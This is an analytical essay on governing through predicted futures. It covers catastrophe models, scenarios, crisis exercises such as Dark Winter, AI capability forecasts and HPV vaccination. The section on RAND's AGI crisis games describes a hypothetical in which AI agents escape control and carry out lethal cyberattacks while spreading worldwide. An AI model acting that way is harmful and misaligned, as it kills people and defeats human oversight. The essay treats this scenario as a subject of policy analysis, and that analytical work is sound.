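# Governing through futures: preemption, precaution and the politics of anticipation

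## What it means to govern through a future

Anticipatory action is action taken now whose stated cause is a future event. For example, a ministry might order a poultry cull because a bird virus might one day spread between people, or a government might go to war to forestall an attack. Governments govern through a future when they use such an event to justify laws, spending or force. Geographers, anthropologists and security scholars have studied this practice since the early 2000s, at first in counterterrorism, pandemic planning and climate policy.

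The geographer Ben Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, begins with the oddity that bombs fall, officials track birds and firms trade carbon because of something that "has not and may never happen", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Brian Massumi. A cause normally comes before its effect, but here the supposed cause lies in the future and never occurs if the action works. Massumi calls this a "future cause". An entry in the online Dictionary of War explains it as a quasi-cause, a threat that can change the present although it does not yet exist in the ordinary sense.

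The economist Frank Knight offered an older and less mysterious explanation in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which pointed out that people respond to an "image" of a future state of affairs. In Knight's view, a nonexistent situation influences people only in a figurative sense, because the influence has to pass through something that already exists. Anderson's phrase "the presence of the future" applies a similar idea to whole governments. A pandemic that has not begun can influence people through things that exist now, such as a curve on a graph, a planning document, a newspaper story or a feeling of dread. One can investigate this influence by finding out who drew the graph, who believed it and which official signed the resulting order.

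### Three threats after 2001

Looking ahead is not new in politics. Stockdale (2016), in *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security*, quotes Machiavelli's advice that rulers should foresee coming crises as well as attend to present ones, and warns against overstating the novelty of what followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Imagination did gain importance after the attacks. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, found that the security services had used too little imagination to foresee and preempt them. This finding, which de Goede, Simon and Hoijtink (2014), in *Performing preemption*, count among the most discussed in the Commission's report, is hard to act on because no agency can show that it has imagined enough.

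Anderson writes that liberal democracies did most to formalise and legitimise anticipatory action in response to terrorism, epidemics of diseases that cross from animals to people, and abrupt climate change. Officials and experts saw each threat as potentially catastrophic, able to alter the conditions of life permanently. They also thought its source was hard to identify, as when terrorists blend into a population, and that the disaster was already incubating, so early warnings such as "radicalisation" might reveal it.

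If disaster incubates inside ordinary life, foiling one plot or stamping out one outbreak does not end the danger, so anticipatory action has to be permanent. It also has to be selective. Terrorists use the same flights and banks as everybody else, viruses spread through the poultry trade and air travel, and carbon emissions come from the activity that makes economies grow. A government that wants to keep commerce and free movement cannot just shut these down, so it tries to separate good circulation from bad. Anderson sees this as a dilemma peculiar to liberal rule, which has to guard against uncertainty but also leave room for it, because freedom and profit depend on the unexpected.

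In *Precaution, Preemption*, de Goede and Randalls (2009) find that people often perceive both terrorism and climate change as "total threats", but the two differ a great deal physically. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air and know that it warms the planet, although the size, timing and place of the harm remain uncertain. Nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting the next terrorist cell.

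### Risk, uncertainty and surprise

Knight's book explains why working out the odds of each disaster and acting on them often fails. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Measurement needs a group of similar cases. Some bottles burst in every champagne cellar, but at a nearly constant rate, so the producer treats breakage as a fixed cost, like labour. An insurer can't tell which house will burn this year, but with thousands of houses on its books, it hardly needs to. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group of cases to measure, because the decision is almost unique.

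The manufacturer will still reach an estimate and will probably attach some degree of confidence to it, such as so many chances in a hundred, which makes it look like a probability. Knight thought this resemblance "fatally misleading". The one-in-six chance for a die comes from calculation and the chance of a house fire comes from statistics, but the manufacturer's figure is only a measure of how far the manufacturer trusts a judgement. Knight did not treat the difference as absolute, because nothing is wholly unique. One can always assemble a loose class of comparable cases and check how often the same person has judged well before.

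Influenza fits both sides of this distinction. Seasonal flu returns every winter, so we have long records of it. Pandemics have come only a handful of times in the past century, each time with a different virus and after travel and farming had changed. A planner who averages them is somewhere between the insurer and the manufacturer.

Anderson describes three ways of relating to a future that is open in this sense. The oldest is prudent foresight, a ruler's good judgement in dealing with fortune, as in Machiavelli's advice. Probability came later. Statisticians count how often events have happened and use that frequency to predict how often they will happen, which suits cases like bottles and houses. More recently, planners have also begun listing possible surprises, including improbable ones, and asking how each might unfold. Anderson calls this premediation, a term borrowed from the media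 scholar Richard Grusin.

Grusin coined the term "premediation" in 2004, according to Mohr (2010), in *Premediating the Future in an Era of Securitization*, to describe how American media after 9/11 worked through possible futures before events could surprise the public. Grusin (2010), in *Remediating 9/11*, distinguishes it from prediction, which treats the future as settled or about to be settled. Premediation maintains many half-formed futures at once, and these affect the present whether or not any of them comes about. Grusin applies the idea to the Iraq war of 2003, arguing, as Barreneche (2011) reports in *Premediation*, that no single scenario mattered much, but the media ran through so many that the war came to seem inevitable. The mechanism is plausible enough, but a tally of scenarios cannot establish that audiences felt this way.

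Security agencies do something similar on purpose. Marieke de Goede's *Beyond risk* (2008) follows premediation from the newsroom into security practice, where officials use the language of risk but also go beyond it by deliberately imagining possible futures. Grusin thought they should do more of this, and in a blog post, *NCTC's failure to premediate terrorism* (2009), objected to press coverage that blamed the US National Counterterrorism Center for failing to "connect the dots", because such criticism treats security as a problem of prediction. The drawback of giving up prediction is that a list of possibilities cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can. If none of the listed attacks happens, they were only ever possibilities, and if an unlisted one happens, the lesson is to lengthen the list.

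People also make calculations under uncertainty. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck held that modern societies face dangers beyond prediction and insurance, and read 9/11 as a demonstration. In *Governing terrorism through risk*, Aradau and van Munster (2007) looked at what the insurance industry did. An official of the US General Accounting Office told Congress that insurers had judged terrorism uninsurable for the time being, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shared the losses. But Congress meant the scheme to be temporary, until a private market developed, and private companies went on selling cover. This is only one industry in one country, and it had public money behind it, but it is still evidence against Beck's unqualified claim. People routinely use estimates to price what Knight would call uncertainty, and problems arise when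 others later mistake those estimates for frequencies.

### Styles, practices and logics

Anderson breaks anticipatory action down into styles, practices and logics. An influenza pandemic that starts in poultry can illustrate all of them.

A style is a way of talking about the future in general. Health officials who describe the next pandemic as a surprise, bound to differ from the last one, have adopted the style of premediation. This description limits what they can sensibly do, because they can't make a firm forecast or rely much on past death tolls. Anderson notes that styles are also circular, because statements about what the future is like serve as their own justification. For example, if the future is surprising by nature, a decade without a pandemic is no evidence against one occurring.

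Practices give a particular future its content. For a pandemic, modellers calculate many possible outbreaks, writers imagine a city in quarantine, and officials rehearse the first week in a tabletop exercise. Together, these practices specify where the disease would spread, how many people would die and when hospitals would fill up.

Logics guide and justify what people then do. Under precaution, a government halts an identified danger before the damage becomes irreversible, for instance by closing the markets where an infected flock was on sale. Under preemption, it intervenes before any definite threat has formed; Anderson's example from disease control is the creation of new viruses. Under preparedness, it accepts that a pandemic may come anyway and builds the capacity to respond and recover. A single government can use all three logics at once, and Anderson expects them to coexist.

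The sequence can also stop partway. Apocalyptic pictures of climate change are extremely vivid, but Anderson points to a debate over whether they leave people apathetic. So showing that a prediction produced a policy requires tracing the steps from the picture to the decision, not just showing that the picture was frightening and the policy came afterwards.

### Who developed the analysis

Anderson brought together about a decade of work from several disciplines. Much of it draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault and the idea of government as the "conduct of conduct", which Aradau and van Munster describe as the practices meant to shape or guide how people behave.

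François Ewald, a French philosopher who had written on the history of insurance, published an influential account of precaution in English in 2002. The social theorist Melinda Cooper wrote in 2006 about the link between biological research and the war on terror, and Massumi's essay on preemption followed in 2007. That same year, Aradau and van Munster brought the discussion of precaution into international relations. The anthropologists Andrew Lakoff and Stephen Collier published papers in 2007 and 2008 on preparedness in US public health and domestic security. The political scientist de Goede worked on terrorist financing and premediation. In 2009 the anthropologist Vincanne Adams, the historian of science Michelle Murphy and the sociologist Adele Clarke described a "regime of anticipation", a social order in which people have to live and act with the future in mind. Anderson's synthesis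 followed in 2010.

Several of these authors were writing while the United States and its allies fought in Iraq, and they took many of their main examples from the war on terror. That probably influenced the theory, because anticipatory action seems more sinister when the example is the Iraq war than when it is vaccination.

### What the analysis can settle

Scholars who take this approach ask how a future came to justify an action, whose lives the action protects and who bears the losses. Anderson stresses that protecting some lives can mean abandoning or destroying others. The bird culls are a mild case. Western states preparing for avian flu had birds killed beyond their own borders. A farmer loses the flock immediately, whether or not the virus ever changes, while much of the benefit may go to people in other countries. De Goede and Randalls argue that images of catastrophe can also do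 political harm by taking an issue out of ordinary debate and making disagreement look illegitimate.

Finding out whether the virus will mutate requires virology. Studying how officials used the prediction cannot settle the question, because a vivid prediction that suits the people in power can still be correct, and a modest, careful one can still be wrong.

Anderson doesn't think that showing how anticipatory action works is enough to refute it, and rejects any "facile denunciation" of such action. Anderson also rejects the vaguer complaint that acting early always closes off an open future, because the people who act early already assume that the future will stay open. Anderson wants critics to ask which lives a measure saves or abandons, who decides, and with what effects. Those seem like the right questions, but they don't provide a test for when the protection justifies the losses. A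 minister deciding on a cull would still need epidemiology and a view about compensating farmers.

Anderson also limits the argument to the liberal democracies of North America and western Europe, where governments try to protect both personal freedom and the freedom of commerce. Anyone who applies it to China or the Gulf states has to show that it fits there.

Governments and companies now also justify action by predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), which Anderson's 2010 paper does not cover. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. There are no past AGIs from which to calculate a frequency, so a percentage chance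 of AGI by a given year is an estimate in Knight's sense, and the forecaster's record is one of the few available checks on it. Governments cannot inspect a future superintelligence, but they can regulate compute because it already exists, for example by counting chips and stopping them at a border.

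## Making a future present: numbers, stories and exercises

An official can encounter a future superintelligence in a chart of AI progress, a scenario set in 2027 or a crisis exercise. Anderson sorts such practices into calculation, imagination and performance, which rest on different evidence. Modellers extrapolate from things people have counted. Scenario writers rely on what a group of participants knows or believes, and players in an exercise come away with the experience of living through the event.

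### Catastrophe models

Insurers use catastrophe models for rare and very costly events such as hurricanes, terrorist attacks and pandemics. Anderson's example is the infectious disease model of Risk Management Solutions, which sells such tools. Its modellers use virology, epidemiology, surveillance data and case studies of past epidemics to generate about 2,000 possible pandemics, which differ in how infectious and lethal the virus is, where and when it breaks out, and what countermeasures people take. They estimate the losses from each, and the insurer gets death tolls, maps of the spread and a curve that shows the chance of losing more than any given amount.

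A model with four events works in the same way. Suppose the losses are in millions of dollars.

| Event | Chance per year | Loss | Chance × loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | 9% |
| B | 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 18% |
| C | 0.2% | 300 | 0.6 | 27% |
| D | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 45% |

The fourth column adds up to an expected loss of $2.2 million a year, the average over a very long run of years. No single year matches that average, because the insurer loses nothing in about 97 years out of 100 and at least $10 million in each of the others.

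Event D accounts for 45% of the total, and because it is the rarest event, the modellers know least about its probability. If they double their guess from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected loss rises from 2.2 to 3.2. Doubling the probability of event A, for which they probably have decent records, raises it only to 2.4.

Waiting for more data doesn't help much. The chance of a century without event D is about 90% if the true yearly probability is 0.1%, and about 82% if it is 0.2%. Observing such a century would therefore hardly favour one guess over the other, and the insurer has to set a premium this year.

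Anderson points out that this kind of calculation puts very different harms, such as lost working days and deaths, into one set of results, and that it separates the elements of a disaster, so a planner can see how much worse a more infectious virus would make things. Both effects are useful to someone who has to divide a budget between floods and influenza. The danger is that planners will treat 2,000 simulated pandemics as 2,000 observations, when modellers derived them from a handful of real ones. Any type of pandemic the modellers left out adds nothing to the expected loss, however likely it is.

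### METR's time horizon

The best-known calculation about the future of AI is a trend line from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly software tasks, and rates each one by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is its "time horizon". In METR's original data, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours.

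People extrapolate from these numbers to estimate when models will reach a one-month horizon. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 9.5 months, until around September 2027. At the older rate of seven months, it would take about 18 months, until mid-2028.

The starting point is less certain than the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the faster rate. Estimates for single models can be much less certain. In *I underestimated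 AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR then had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person.

The extrapolation works only if developers keep improving their models at the recent rate and the human times for long tasks are roughly right. Month-long tasks also have to resemble the shorter ones, which is doubtful. In a note on common misreadings of the chart, METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve working with other people. None of the tasks involved interacting with a person, so we can't tell from METR's data whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need a manager's feedback along the way.

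Policy arguments usually need more than this, because they concern jobs or research in general. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The November update also included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

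Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons the trend implies are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the implied horizons from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the index alone.

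The trend is good evidence that models will soon complete many month-long software tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence that they will be able to do a month of somebody's job. People often use it to argue for the second claim. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously, and finds that those who repost the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. In its own note, METR complains that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

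### Scenarios and AI 2027

During the Cold War, researchers at RAND, the American policy research organisation, were the first to call scenarios a technique. Anderson gives a more recent example from Foresight, the British government's futures unit. Foresight wanted to know how to design the country's infrastructure for an uncertain climate, and published four scenarios called Perpetual Motion, Urban Colonies, Tribal Trading and Good Intentions. Tribal Trading is set after a series of extreme climatic events, in a world of empty cities and clustered rural communities. It comes with an artist's impression, a timeline from 2005 to 2055 that explains how this world came about, and short stories about people who live in it.

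Such a scenario is built from what the participants know, much of which they have never written down. The main test is whether the result seems plausible. Foresight warned readers not to use any one scenario as a prediction, and spent a year taking the set to workshops with retail and logistics businesses and others.

That warning matters because adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has six turning points, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 26% chance. Readers have some protection when four incompatible scenarios are published side by side, since they can't believe all of them, but none when they are given a single story with dates in it.

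The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a single story with dated events, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over the company's programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Unlike Foresight, it was written so that readers could check it, and it makes many specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

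The group has also kept revising its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) focuses on the "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved the median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of faster growth in METR's data. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and so cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

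By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were looking for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they admit that they don't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how far growth in the horizon will speed up. According to METR's note on misreadings, changing the setting for this speed-up in the group's model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. The setting has the same role as the guessed probability of event D, but far more depends on it.

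The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They call for companies to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had given this less than a 4% chance.

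Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate behind the revision. METR also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures authors deserve credit for publishing their changes of mind, but anyone who cites *AI 2027* in a policy debate ought to say which version of the forecast they mean.

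### Dark Winter

In performance, the most physical of Anderson's practices, people act out the future. Four organisations held an exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* describes how former officials played members of the National Security Council, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president, and working journalists played the press. Over three meetings, which covered two weeks of game time, the council had to deal with a smallpox attack first detected in Oklahoma City.

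*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) presents the exercise as a way to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in such an attack. The designers also wanted to persuade people. According to Lakoff's *Unprepared*, they reviewed 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and took the rate of spread from one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They didn't think this rate was the most likely, but it would produce a cascading crisis. Players watched simulated news reports with images of dying patients and ran out of their 12 million doses of vaccine. No decision available to them could have prevented the disaster.

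In *Dr. Peggy Hamburg testifies before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee*, Margaret Hamburg, who played the health secretary, defends the assumptions as plausible and even conservative. She describes models in which, without effective intervention, cases increased tenfold every two to three weeks. Starting from the 3,000 people infected in the attack, three rounds of tenfold growth lead to 3 million cases. Threefold growth over the same three rounds would lead to 81,000, which would still be a catastrophe but would call for a different amount of vaccine and perhaps different laws.

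Some of what the players learned doesn't depend on the growth rate. A governor and the attorney general argued over whether the president should take control of the states' National Guard units, and discovering such a dispute before an epidemic is useful. But the exercise couldn't show how likely an attack was, and because every choice led to disaster, it couldn't show which policy worked best.

### AGI crisis games

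RAND now runs similar exercises about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which ten to sixteen people advise the US president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. RAND ran the scenario four times in 2025 with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

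The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players in every group asked for better ways to trace an attack to its source. They also identified measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

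In another RAND scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company announces that it has done so and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The players' choices depended heavily on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage, but the game can't test whether that advantage is real.

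*Intelligence Rising* is a longer game in which teams play governments and technology companies, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies usually stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams frequently stole model weights or algorithms from one another. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, and the side that expected to lose often used military force to stop the other from deploying it. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

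These findings come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, who were recalling almost 200 hours of play. Players predictably race, because the game assumes something like a race from the start and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The recurring thefts and broken promises are more informative, because players chose those themselves. RAND's designers likewise chose to emphasise loss of control, because the harm could be very large even though it is unclear how it would come about, so players' later requests for defences against rogue AI agents are not evidence that such agents are likely.

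### Effects on decisions

Dark Winter has the best-documented influence of these cases. Biological weapons experts had repeatedly described a possible attack to officials in the late 1990s, but Lakoff finds that the descriptions alone didn't convey the experts' sense of urgency. After the exercise, the organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and leading members of Congress, and showed a video of the simulated epidemic at a congressional hearing. The committee chairman likened it to being in the middle of a film, and had asked the staff how it ended. In July 2001 Nunn told a House subcommittee that the attack was only a test but "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". NTI's *U.S. Not Prepared for Biological Weapons Attack* records that he then made twelve recommendations.

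Soon afterwards, federal spending on biodefence rose rapidly, and some of it paid for a national programme of further exercises. But the attacks of 11 September came seven weeks after Nunn's testimony, and the anthrax letters came soon after that. Hamburg told the Senate that the real anthrax cases had proved the threat "more forcefully than I ever could". Even before the exercise, the Centers for Disease Control was giving local health departments $40 million a year to prepare for bioterrorism and had ordered 40 million new doses of smallpox vaccine. The record therefore supports only the smaller claim that Dark Winter gave Congress a list of proposals and a group of well-known advocates before the money became available.

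Spending large sums didn't guarantee that the lessons were learned. *Bioterrorism and Pandemic Response* (2017) notes that reviews of the American response to Ebola in 2014–16 concluded that the country still hadn't learned the lessons of Dark Winter.

There is less evidence for the other practices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit scenario planning with helping Shell outperform other oil companies in the 1973 oil crisis, but Shell is one firm, and its case became famous because it did well. METR's assessment of Anthropic clearly changed the AI Futures forecasts, but that doesn't show that such assessments change laws.

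AGI exercises have reached officials. RAND's Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a day of scenarios in 2025, after which CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urged governments to act immediately. Attendance and recommendations don't show whether any minister then decided differently.

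A vivid future can also leave people unmoved, as apocalyptic images of climate change may have done. Anderson lists boredom alongside stress and excitement among players' feelings during an exercise, and a bored official may well leave thinking that the danger is another department's responsibility. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* report that running the game made them more worried about war between the great powers, but that they often still found it hard to accept what continued progress at the game's pace would mean, or to reconcile it with their daily lives.

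## How anticipation works on people

Predictions affect how people live, though few ever take part in a crisis exercise or study a chart of AI progress. Someone with a family history of breast cancer may take a genetic test, go for a scan every year and have children earlier than planned because of an illness that hasn't appeared. In *Anticipation* (2009), Adams, Murphy and Clarke try to explain this way of living. Their essay came out in *Re-tooling Subjectivities*, a special issue of the journal *Subjectivity* on feminist science and technology studies, a field that examines how science, technology and gender shape one another.

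Adams, Murphy and Clarke's central claim is that anticipation "gives speculation the authority to act in the present". Speculation can't act by itself, so this must mean that people such as doctors, officials and parents accept a forecast as sufficient reason to do something, and to ask others to do it, where they might once have wanted evidence of a harm already under way. Adams, Murphy and Clarke think this has gone so far that living towards the future is a defining quality of the present, and that forecasts are displacing the sciences of what actually exists.

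Anderson, writing a year later, mostly studied how governments act on predictions of disaster. The 2009 essay is more concerned with duty and feeling. Ignoring a cancer risk, unlike ignoring a weather forecast, makes a person look irresponsible, even if they never get cancer. Clinics, schools, employers, advertisers and relatives all help enforce this duty, so no single authority has to.

### The five dimensions

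Adams, Murphy and Clarke break anticipation down into injunction, abduction, optimisation, preparedness and possibility.

Injunction is the moral demand to find out what may happen and to live with the uncertainty. For example, a person who takes a genetic test learns a probability and then has to organise their life around it. A person who refuses the test is still subject to the demand, because refusing is now a decision too, and relatives can disapprove of it.

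The authors use "abduction" in two senses. In the logic of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, it means reasoning from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. If the lawn is wet on a dry morning, a sprinkler would explain it, but so would a burst pipe, so the reasoning only gives someone a reason to look further. Forecasters often reason this way as they move back and forth between past records, present signs and possible futures. Abduction also means kidnapping, and a predicted future can take people away from the life they were leading, as when a test result turns a healthy person into a patient.

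Optimisation is a citizen's responsibility to secure the "best possible" future, not only to avoid harm. A healthy woman of thirty may never need frozen eggs, but once the procedure exists, she can feel negligent if she doesn't freeze hers.

In their essay, Adams, Murphy and Clarke use "preparedness" to mean living in preparation for a trauma that may come. Emergency planners use the word more narrowly. They want to know whether a family by a river has a boat and clean water. Adams, Murphy and Clarke would also want to know how years of expecting a flood affect the family.

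Possibility is the hopeful side of anticipation. People keep hoping for more, especially from science and technology. For example, some parents pay a company to store blood from their newborn's umbilical cord, partly because it might be used in treatments that nobody has developed yet.

### HPV vaccination

Vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), one of the essay's examples, involves all five. HPV spreads through sex and is very common. Most infections clear up without treatment, but a few persist, and some of those cause cervical cancer, usually decades later. The vaccine prevents new infections but can't cure an existing one, so it works best before a girl is exposed to the virus. Health services therefore offer it to girls aged about nine to fourteen, to prevent a disease of adult women that most of the girls would never have developed.

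The case for HPV vaccination began with abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain the evidence. In the early 1980s the German virologist Harald zur Hausen and colleagues found HPV DNA in cervical tumours. A virus that causes the cancer would explain this finding, and also why the disease followed patterns of sexual contact. After a great deal of further testing, that hypothesis led to the forecast that vaccinating a twelve-year-old girl would prevent cancer when she was forty-five. The girl is also figuratively abducted, in the sense of kidnapped, because she now has an adult's disease to think about and perhaps an awkward conversation about sex.

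The injunction falls mainly on the girl's parents, who get a letter and have to decide whether to have her vaccinated. Optimisation affects the timing, since a dose at twelve does more good than one at twenty. Preparedness continues into adulthood, because the vaccine doesn't cover every dangerous type of HPV and doctors advise vaccinated women to keep going for screening. The sense of what is possible has also grown. In 2020 the World Health Organization launched a strategy to eliminate cervical cancer as a public health problem, a goal that would have seemed extravagant when the first vaccine went on sale in 2006.

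Adams, Murphy and Clarke argue that fear and hope together tie people to a predicted future. Their argument resembles Massumi's idea of the "affective fact", a threat that has real effects because people feel it, but it gives hope an equal part. In HPV vaccination the two feelings support each other, since parents have little reason to worry about a twelve-year-old's cervix until somebody offers them a way to protect it.

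Fear can also lead parents to refuse the vaccine. Henschke, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes*, a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, checked the harms that people most often report on social media. They found no link between the vaccine and infertility, paralysis or chronic fatigue syndrome, and none with sexual activity, which some parents had expected it to encourage. But a mother who refuses the vaccine because she fears it will make her daughter infertile is living in anticipation as much as one who books the appointment. The theory helps explain why parents find the decision heavy, but it doesn't predict what they will decide.

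### The vaccine's effect on cancer

When the essay appeared, nobody could know how many cancers the vaccine would prevent, because it had been on sale for three years and the disease takes decades to develop. Regulators had relied on trials that counted precancerous changes in the cervix.

Henschke and colleagues can now report on cancer itself, using 225 studies of more than 132 million people. Women who had the vaccine at 16 or younger had an 80% lower risk of cervical cancer (95% interval 56% to 91%). When the reviewers pooled cohort studies without that age limit, the reduction was 63%. Severe precancerous changes, which are unpleasant to treat even when no cancer follows, fell by 74% among those vaccinated by 16.

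The reviewers rate this evidence as moderately certain. Most of it comes from comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated girls, who may differ in other ways, such as how often they later go for screening. Randomised trials avoid that problem. However, *Human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination for the prevention of cervical cancer*, a Cochrane review of the trials, concludes that they probably understate the benefit for children who have never had the virus, because they also enrolled older participants, some of whom may already have had it.

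Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 unvaccinated women would develop cervical cancer, and that the 80% reduction lasts for life. Vaccinating 1,000 girls then prevents 8 cancers, or one for every 125 girls. At the ends of the interval, the figure is one for every 110 or one for every 179. Adams, Murphy and Clarke are right that the programme involves a great many girls, here 990 in every 1,000, in an illness they were never going to have. But nobody can identify the other ten in advance, and a course of injections for 125 people seems a small burden for preventing one cancer.

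The word "speculation" is too broad in the essay if it covers both this forecast and much weaker ones. Vaccine researchers had a known cause, randomised trials and a very large group of similar cases. In Knight's terms, their forecast was much closer to the insurer's estimate of house fires than to the manufacturer's judgement about a new factory. A parent deciding about a vaccine needs to know which kind of forecast it is, and the five dimensions don't help with that.

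The results also bear on the claim that anticipation expands to earlier ages and new places. HPV vaccination fits this claim, but there is a good biological reason for vaccinating in girlhood, which the figures by age confirm. As for new places, Henschke and colleagues see particular potential for vaccination in countries where screening is unaffordable or impractical.

Planning for a predicted crisis can also displace care for problems people already have. This concern, also raised in the essay, is most serious in such countries. A woman of forty with a precancerous lesion needs screening and treatment, and a vaccine does very little for her. A health ministry might well find a vaccination campaign easier to fund than permanent clinics. The World Health Organization tries to prevent this by setting targets for screening and treatment as well as vaccination, but countries still need the money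 to build and run clinics. To find out whether vaccination displaces other care, researchers would have to compare spending on screening before and after the vaccine was introduced, preferably alongside spending in similar countries that didn't introduce it. A similar comparison could show whether emergency planning takes money from ordinary hospital care.

Despite the good results, one of the essay's concerns still applies. A programme can work very well and still put most of the responsibility for a shared infection on girls and their parents. Of the 225 studies, 177 reported only on females and 11 only on males. Cervical cancer is an obvious reason to study women first, but men also carry and spread the virus and can get other cancers from it.

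### How widespread is it?

Adams, Murphy and Clarke interpret a set of cases and don't measure how many people live in anticipation. An essay of this kind can show that some people live this way and describe it well enough for others to recognise. Showing that anticipation defines the present moment would also require comparing it with earlier periods, when farmers stored grain against famine and families saved for dowries, and considering cases that don't fit.

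It isn't obvious what would count against the theory. If the parent who follows a forecast, the parent who rejects it and the parent who lies awake over it all count as living in anticipation, then hardly anyone is left out. A defender of the theory could reply that a regime doesn't depend on belief, since a school can demand a vaccination certificate whatever the parents think. That is true, but it makes the theory even harder to test. It would be more useful to look for widely known predictions that haven't changed anyone's sense of what they ought to do, and then ask why they had no effect when others did.

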